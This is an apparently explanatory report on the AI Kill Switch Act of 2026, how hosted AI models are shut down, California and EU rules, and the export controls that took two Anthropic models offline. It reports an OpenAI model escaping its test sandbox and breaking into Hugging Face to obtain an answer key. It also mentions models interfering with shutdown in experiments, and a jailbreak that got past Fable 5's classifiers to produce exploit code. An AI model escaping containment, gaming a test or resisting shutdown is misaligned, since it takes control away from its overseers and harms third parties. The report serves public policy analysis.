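# Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act and the push to pass it in the 2026 lame duck session

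## The bill, its sponsor and the lame duck session

On 9 November 2026, six days after the US midterm elections, Representative Ted Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress should pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members arrived. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It can be done in a lame duck session." The bill, H.R. 9917, concerns the emergency shutdown of AI systems. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. On 18 November House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which includes all the party's House members. He ran unopposed. Political Wire's *Ted Lieu Is Elected House Democratic Caucus Chair* (2026), quoting Politico, ranks the post fourth in the party's House leadership.

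The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have 15 days to report any of four kinds of serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict the system or switch it off. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

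In this debate, "kill switch" can mean either the technical ability to stop an AI system or the legal power to order someone else to stop it. The bill includes both, and either can exist without the other. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic evidently had the technical means, but the government had no law written for the purpose. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". They also point to the opposite gap, which is that no rule requires developers to keep a working means of intervention.

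### The vocabulary of the bill

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, over months and on thousands of chips, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so companies guard them, and a company that publishes them cannot take them back. Developers call a model with published weights "open-weight". Lieu's examples are closed-weight models, whose weights are not published. In CNBC's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he argued that the bill should pass quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

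Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Every chatbot reply requires it, usually on computers that the AI company owns or rents. The ability to stop inference is first among those the bill would require. The bill relies on the terms "inference" and "model weights" but doesn't define either, so DHS might have to decide in its rules exactly what they cover.

A frontier model is among the most capable models of its time and is very expensive to train. The bill doesn't use the term, and instead uses a $100 million threshold to determine which models it covers. Lieu was concerned about who controls such models well before he proposed the bill. In December 2025, he warned that only a few private companies had access to them and backed a federal plan to supply universities and government with computing capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls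 for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks*.

An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to use them. It can write and run programs, visit websites or log in to other machines without waiting for a person between steps. Lieu describes a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI, so the bill covers both the agent and the model inside it.

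Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and their other machines. In *AI is already too powerful*, an opinion piece of 14 August, Lieu (2026) explained the term using the case that had prompted much of the summer's alarm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given a model a cybersecurity test in a sandbox. The model escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a large platform for AI developers, to get the answer key.

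That test is a form of red-teaming, in which people attack a system or provoke it into failing to find its weaknesses before others do. The bill does define red-teaming, as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. The definition matters because the bill does not count an event during red-teaming "or other structured testing" as an incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test.

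DHS is the cabinet department whose responsibilities include border security, disaster response and protecting civilian computer networks. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles network protection, helping to defend federal networks and advising the operators of infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. The bill would amend the part of the Homeland Security Act that governs CISA. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the new powers and exercise them through CISA's Director, and would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing any emergency order.

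Under the constitutional doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also choose to displace all state law in a field. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and allows stricter state rules, while a federal "ceiling" displaces those too. Preemption has been the most persistent dispute in American AI policy, and the kill switch bill mostly avoids it. The bill's one express override of state law would shield the nonpublic information that companies give DHS from state and local open-records laws. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that made federal standards a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast.

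### The weeks after an election

A lame duck session is the part of a Congress between a November election and the arrival of the new members. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats can still vote, and the old majority still runs each chamber. Under the Twentieth Amendment, members' terms end at noon on 3 January, so the 119th Congress has until 3 January 2027 to finish its work. Lieu's interview took place just under eight weeks before that deadline, a period that includes Thanksgiving and Christmas.

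At the end of November, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, where it was sent after its introduction in July. The bill will expire at the end of the 119th Congress unless the House and the Senate both pass it in identical words. Lieu could introduce the same text in the 120th Congress, but it would have a new number and start again in committee.

Democrats won both chambers in the election, as Giella (2026) reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. In December, however, Lieu still needs a Republican House to take up his bill, and he is still vice chair of the minority's caucus. *Rep. Ted Lieu to become first Asian American chair* (2026), in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, reports that he becomes chair when the new Congress begins. His party will control the House agenda by then, but President Trump said before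 the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. A bill passed in December would at least not reach him as the product of a Democratic Congress. Giella thinks Trump may have to reconsider that stance on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

The bill would also give DHS 90 days from enactment to issue the rules on shutdown capability. If Trump signed it on December 31, the rules would be due at the end of March 2027.

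### Lieu and Moran

Lieu has more technical training than most members of Congress. He earned degrees in computer science and political science at Stanford University and a law degree at Georgetown, then clerked on a federal appeals court, according to *About Ted*, a biography from his campaign, Lieu for Congress. He served four years on active duty in the Air Force and stayed in its reserve until 2021, when he retired as a colonel. He represents California's 36th district, in Los Angeles County, and is in his sixth term. He sits on the Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees, according to his office's *Meet Ted* (2012, last revised August 2026).

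Lieu's standing on AI comes mostly from two panels. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a bipartisan, 24-member House task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Lieu was co-chair. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and in December 2024 produced 85 recommendations, a figure given in the news items on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Lieu's office. The second panel is the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which Jeffries launched on 9 December 2025 to build up the party's expertise in AI policy. Zoe Lofgren's office's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025) lists Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs.

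The task force's report led to Lieu's previous AI bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516. He and Obernolte introduced it on 27 April 2026, according to the congressional record and his office's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Some accounts put it in May, probably because Lieu's website lists a CNBC report on the "new" bill under 27 May. The bill combines more than 20 existing bipartisan proposals, including measures to promote voluntary technical standards, give researchers access to shared computing, raise penalties for AI-enabled fraud and protect whistleblowers.

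Lieu told CNBC that his earlier AI bill was "not designed to be controversial" (*AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). It leaves out preemption and compulsory testing of AI systems in places such as critical infrastructure. Less than three months later, he proposed letting a cabinet secretary order a company's main product offline. He attributes the kill switch bill to two incidents in between, Anthropic's in June and OpenAI's in July. The dates fit that explanation, but a draft of the bill is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so work on the bill began before the disclosure of the incident that gave it most of its publicity.

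According to his office, Nathaniel Moran attended West Point and then Texas Tech, where he earned a bachelor's degree, an MBA and a law degree. He sat on the city council of Tyler, in east Texas, and served as Smith County Judge from 2016 before voters in the First District elected him to Congress in 2022. He serves on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, the Ethics Committee and the select committee on China. Neither he nor Lieu is listed as a member of the Homeland Security Committee, which holds their bill, so both depend on colleagues to advance it.

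Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, on 25 June, four weeks before the kill switch bill. Under the act, as described in his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to endanger the public or national security. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity, such as an attempt to resist shutdown or the theft of model weights, within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, including evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

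Moran's earlier bill would give the government information but no power to stop anything. Unlike the kill switch bill, it would require developers to report certain dangerous capabilities as well as events. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a company could have to report the same incident to Commerce within seven days and to DHS within fifteen.

Moran presents both bills as compatible with continued growth in the AI industry. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said when he and Lieu introduced the kill switch bill. He also spoke of stewardship and of people keeping the capability to control what they build. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports both bills, credits Moran with leading "a new vanguard of AI policy in the Republican Party". Beall's praise appeared in Moran's own press release and is little evidence of how many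 Republicans would follow him.

### Timeline, June to December 2026

- **2 June:** Trump signs an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review.
- **4 June:** Lieu and his fellow commission co-chairs decline to support a draft AI bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.
- **June:** Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.
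- **25 June:** Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- **23 July:** Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- **6 August:** Lieu says on CNBC that Congress must pass the bill this year.
- **25 September:** OpenAI reports unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites over the summer.
- **3 November:** Democrats win majorities in the House and the Senate.
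- **9 November:** Lieu calls for passage in the lame duck session.
- **18 November:** House Democrats elect Lieu caucus chair.
- **19 November:** Trahan publishes an outline of a revised rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a federal floor.
- **1 December:** Date set for Lieu's public interview on AI policy at the National Press Club in Washington.

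## How a hosted AI model is stopped, and earlier attempts to require it

A company that sells access to a closed-weight model runs the model itself, and customers use it over the internet. The company can therefore cut off service at several points. Some of these cutoffs affect one customer, and others affect all of them.

### How a company serves a model

The weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. The company copies them to several data centres and loads them into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need. One running copy usually occupies a group of accelerators, and a popular service runs many copies at once, so unplugging one machine would not stop the model. Some of the data centres belong to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which may also sell access to the model to their own customers.

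Requests arrive at a software interface, usually called an API. It checks which account sent the request and whether that account is within its limits, and it often screens the text for prohibited uses. It then passes the request to an available copy of the model and returns the answer. An account may belong to one person or to a business whose product sends requests for thousands of people, whom the AI company can't easily identify.

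An agent adds another program, which often runs on the customer's machine. This program sends the model a description of the task, receives an instruction such as a command to run, carries it out and reports the result. The cycle may repeat hundreds of times. The model stays in the data centre, but the agent can affect anything the program has permission to access.

### From one account to the whole model

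*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest public account of the options. The measures it describes range from blocking individual users to destroying the model.

Blocking an account is the narrowest measure, and it can take effect within seconds or minutes because the interface checks the account on every request. It cuts off that customer and everyone who relies on the customer's product. Someone determined can open a new account, so blocking works best where the company has verified who its users are. The company can also cut off everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services or energy companies. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the company withdraws its model from everyone, because attackers have a second model that is good at hacking and could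 use it to take over the approved accounts.

Limits on the rate of requests are just as quick to impose, and they affect agents far more than people, because an agent may send a request every few seconds while a person may send a few an hour. In another hypothetical case from the same paper, a company's cap on hourly prompts makes agents stop a few minutes into each hour. The company raises the cap, agents become popular, and some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the cap for all but its safety-critical customers, which slows the harm during its months-long search for the people responsible.

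A company can also disable a single capability. Web browsing and running code usually depend on separate tools, and if the company runs those tools, it can switch them off in minutes. It can also filter answers for malware or the genetic sequences of viruses. Products that depend on the disabled feature will break, but others will keep working. Knowledge stored in the weights is much harder to remove, because the company has to retrain the model and test the result. O'Brien and colleagues note that even then, the common method of training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

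A company can keep serving customers by falling back to an earlier version of the model. If that version is still running, the interface can redirect requests to it almost immediately. Otherwise the company has to free up accelerators and load the earlier weights, which may take hours. Software that customers have tuned to the newer model may behave differently on the earlier one. The earlier version may also have the same fault, so a company that doesn't yet understand a problem may have to withdraw several versions at once.

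To end inference, the company sets the interface to refuse all requests for the model and stops the programs running copies of it. This could take minutes if the commands are prepared in advance, and it can interrupt answers partway through. Cutting power to the accelerators would work even if those commands failed, but would also stop anything else running on the same machines. Removing a model from the market, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, does not necessarily end inference, because the company's own staff can keep using the model.

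When inference stops, every product that relies on the model and has no substitute for it stops too. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries, and that customers may leave for a competitor. They recommend that companies arrange substitutes in advance and reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model.

The last step is to take the weights out of service. Unloading them from the accelerators is quick, but anyone with access to the stored copies could load them again. The company can lock or delete those copies. Deleting all of them, including backups, takes longer and is hard for an outsider to verify. It would also destroy an expensive model that investigators might want to examine. O'Brien and colleagues also list a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it, which would preserve the weights.

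For most of these measures, the technical step probably takes less time than noticing the problem and deciding to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Few products depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate longer over models that many businesses rely on, particularly if competitors stay online. They suggest automatic triggers for failures too fast for people to handle, with manual control for cases the monitoring misses. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges already have emergency stops of this kind.

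In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is a reason to keep the controls in systems the model cannot alter.

### What a shutdown cannot reach

All of these measures work only if the company controls the computers running the model. A command from the company will not stop copies that other people run from published or stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

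Copies held by a cloud partner are less clear-cut. If the partner runs them, the developer needs its cooperation to stop them, and how quickly that happens depends on the contract and on how soon someone at the partner responds. If the partner is a foreign company with machines abroad, a US government order to the developer might not bind the partner. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over arrangements that give partners access to the weights.

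When inference ends, an agent receives no further instructions, but whatever it has already started can continue. A program it launched keeps running, and a password it stole remains compromised. Some agent software can also switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. Customers want this feature for ordinary outages, but in an emergency it could let the agent continue its task.

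A shutdown is most useful when a company still has sole control of a model and acts early. A law requiring shutdowns has to specify whose copies of a model it covers, and this question arose immediately in the first serious attempt at such a law, in California.

### The Seoul pledges and California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. That May, while the California legislature was considering the bill, the British and South Korean governments obtained voluntary promises from AI companies at a summit in Seoul. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, to "not develop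 or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below its threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed this as a commitment to halt models.

The promise covers a decision, however, and says little about how to carry it out. A company could keep the promise without ever testing whether it could withdraw a running model quickly. The companies were also to help define the thresholds, in consultation with governments and others, before a summit in France in early 2025. The commitments are still voluntary. The UK government last updated its page on them in February 2025, to record additional signatories.

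SB 1047 would have made the means compulsory. Under the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and had to have that ability before it began training. The definition covered three things:

- the training of a covered model;
- the operation of any covered model that the developer controlled;
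- the operation of all derivatives that the developer controlled, such as fine-tuned versions (copies given further training).

A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. H.R. 9917 has the same $100 million figure.

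The developer would also have had to write down in advance the conditions under which it would shut a model down. When shutting one down, it would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement was the bill's only response to the downstream damage that O'Brien and colleagues had described.

SB 1047 was mostly a kill switch in the technical sense, because no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30 percent for repeat violations. The penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm, such as death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

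### The dispute over open models

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) lists "technically infeasible requirements" among the complaints. Elon Musk supported the bill, and two former OpenAI employees wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to criticise the company for opposing it.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so it didn't require developers of open models to shut down every copy, which would have been infeasible. An analysis for the California State Assembly addressed fears of such a duty, saying that the models people download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". Supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding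 that it lacked certain highly hazardous capabilities.

This answers the objection about shutdown but not the whole complaint. A separate clause would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. Before publishing an open model, its developer would have had to judge what other people might later turn it into. The clause addressed risks that a shutdown can't address once the weights are public, and it was probably the more serious constraint for a company like Meta.

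SB 1047 would also have required owners of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or operate models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have stopped a downloaded model running on a very large rented cluster. But the requirement would not have applied to most downloaded copies, because running one takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

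### The veto

The bill passed both chambers, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to its thresholds. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people used a system and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive.

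Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. He doesn't mention the shutdown duty in the message, so it is poor evidence that he considered a kill switch unworkable. His complaint about thresholds applies equally to H.R. 9917.

### What SB 53 left out

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that is now in force. The law followed a report by experts he had convened, and Jackson notes that the report does not mention a kill switch. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenues above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including how they respond to serious incidents. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15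 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down. A 2025 draft would have made developers disclose whether they had kept that ability. An analysis for the California State Assembly described this as "a disclosure requirement only", in contrast to SB 1047. The enacted list of what developers must publish about a new model omits even this disclosure, so a company can comply without telling anyone whether it can shut its model down.

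Its reporting rules were also narrow. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Wiener called this a mistake. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require death or injury, or damage from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer to subvert its controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these conditions.

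SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. If Congress passed H.R. 9917, companies might be able to file one report instead of two.

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

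### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to SB 1047. It gives officials legal power over general-purpose models, the broad category that includes chatbots, but does not explicitly require an off switch. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risk of losing human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but the Act leaves them to work out how.

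Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

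It is unclear how quickly the Commission could use this power. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also leave it running for customers elsewhere.

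The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system, such as one that employers use to screen job applicants, be able to interrupt it. The EU has postponed the rules for many of these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### California returns to the kill switch

On 18 September, a week after Regnier's warning, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told a state agency to advise on requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, a question he had passed over in 2024. The agency was also to advise on having an independent organisation check continually that the switch worked, whereas SB 1047 had called for annual audits. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

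The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). H.R. 9917 would create the same two kinds of kill switch at the federal level.

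None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The independent checkers are not ready either, since the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them. Moses (2026), in the personal blog post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, expects some version of the shutdown power to pass, but notes that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would start in January 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to bring it in sooner.

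## June 2026: export controls take two Anthropic models offline

The US government forced a frontier model off the market three days after its public release, before California or the EU had the power to remove one. It used export control law, which governs what people in the United States may send or disclose to foreigners.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking attempts. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

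Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 15 June that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had retaliated by putting it on a national security blacklist. The government still helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld. Trump's executive order of 2 June invited companies to submit models for up to 30 days of review and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

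### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later declined to confirm this to a House committee. He said the decision to impose export controls "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation (S&P Global, 2026).

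At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order.

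The order left American citizens and permanent residents free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that if this standard were applied, no frontier developer could release a new model.

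### Two accounts of the danger

In the letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Freifeld, who cited a copy. Lutnick did not explain what those users would do with the models. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

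Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

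Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it because they had access to the comparison models. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains why officials might still have had a reason to act. A government can restrict only models that add to what adversaries can already do, or it can restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous capability. The second approach would cover far more models, but it is easier to administer, and the government doesn't have to wait for proof while the capability spreads. Commerce had not published a standard of either kind.

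Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

### How using a model can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technical information abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules. Companies normally check a planned sale against its published lists of items, destinations and users.

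BIS can also send a company a private "is informed" letter telling it that a particular item now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. BIS had previously sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Kessler told the House committee that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

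Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". For example, if a company in California lets an Indian engineer on a work visa study controlled design files, the law treats this as an export to India.

Whether the rule covers a hosted model depends on what the company is considered to have released. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights fit the law best, because anyone who has them has the technology. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, and could block some of the researchers the company needed to fix the fault.

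Users do receive a model's outputs, and those might count if they contain information necessary to develop or use items that the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks. But most outputs have nothing to do with such items, and Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any type of output.

The order restricted access to the models, which is the hardest thing to fit into the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even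 though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis is "novel and uncertain".

The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to nationals of every foreign country. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. That suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

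Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the legal authority was plausible, and no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

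### From a ban to a filter

A licence requirement controls who may receive something. This one gave Commerce no direct way to make Anthropic slow Fable 5 down, filter certain answers or disable one tool, although companies can make such changes to their own services. Commerce could only bargain for them by offering to lift the requirement.

Commerce could make exceptions for particular recipients, and on 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of "trusted partners", including major US companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

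Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5's users receive a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says government testers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, the case for the original order looks weaker, although strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

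Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it.

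Legion said in its lawsuit that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Spencer Fane's lawyers say customers' contracts typically provide credits for short outages and a right to terminate after very long ones, but may offer little for one lasting 18 days. Even so, Fable 5 was so new that few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model in use for a year would probably have done much more damage.

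Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer's lawyers presume was an effort to comply with the directive. If Anthropic can sort its users by nationality, Americans could keep their access under a future order that cuts off foreigners.

### OpenAI's staggered release

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, because they wanted time to test its security. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

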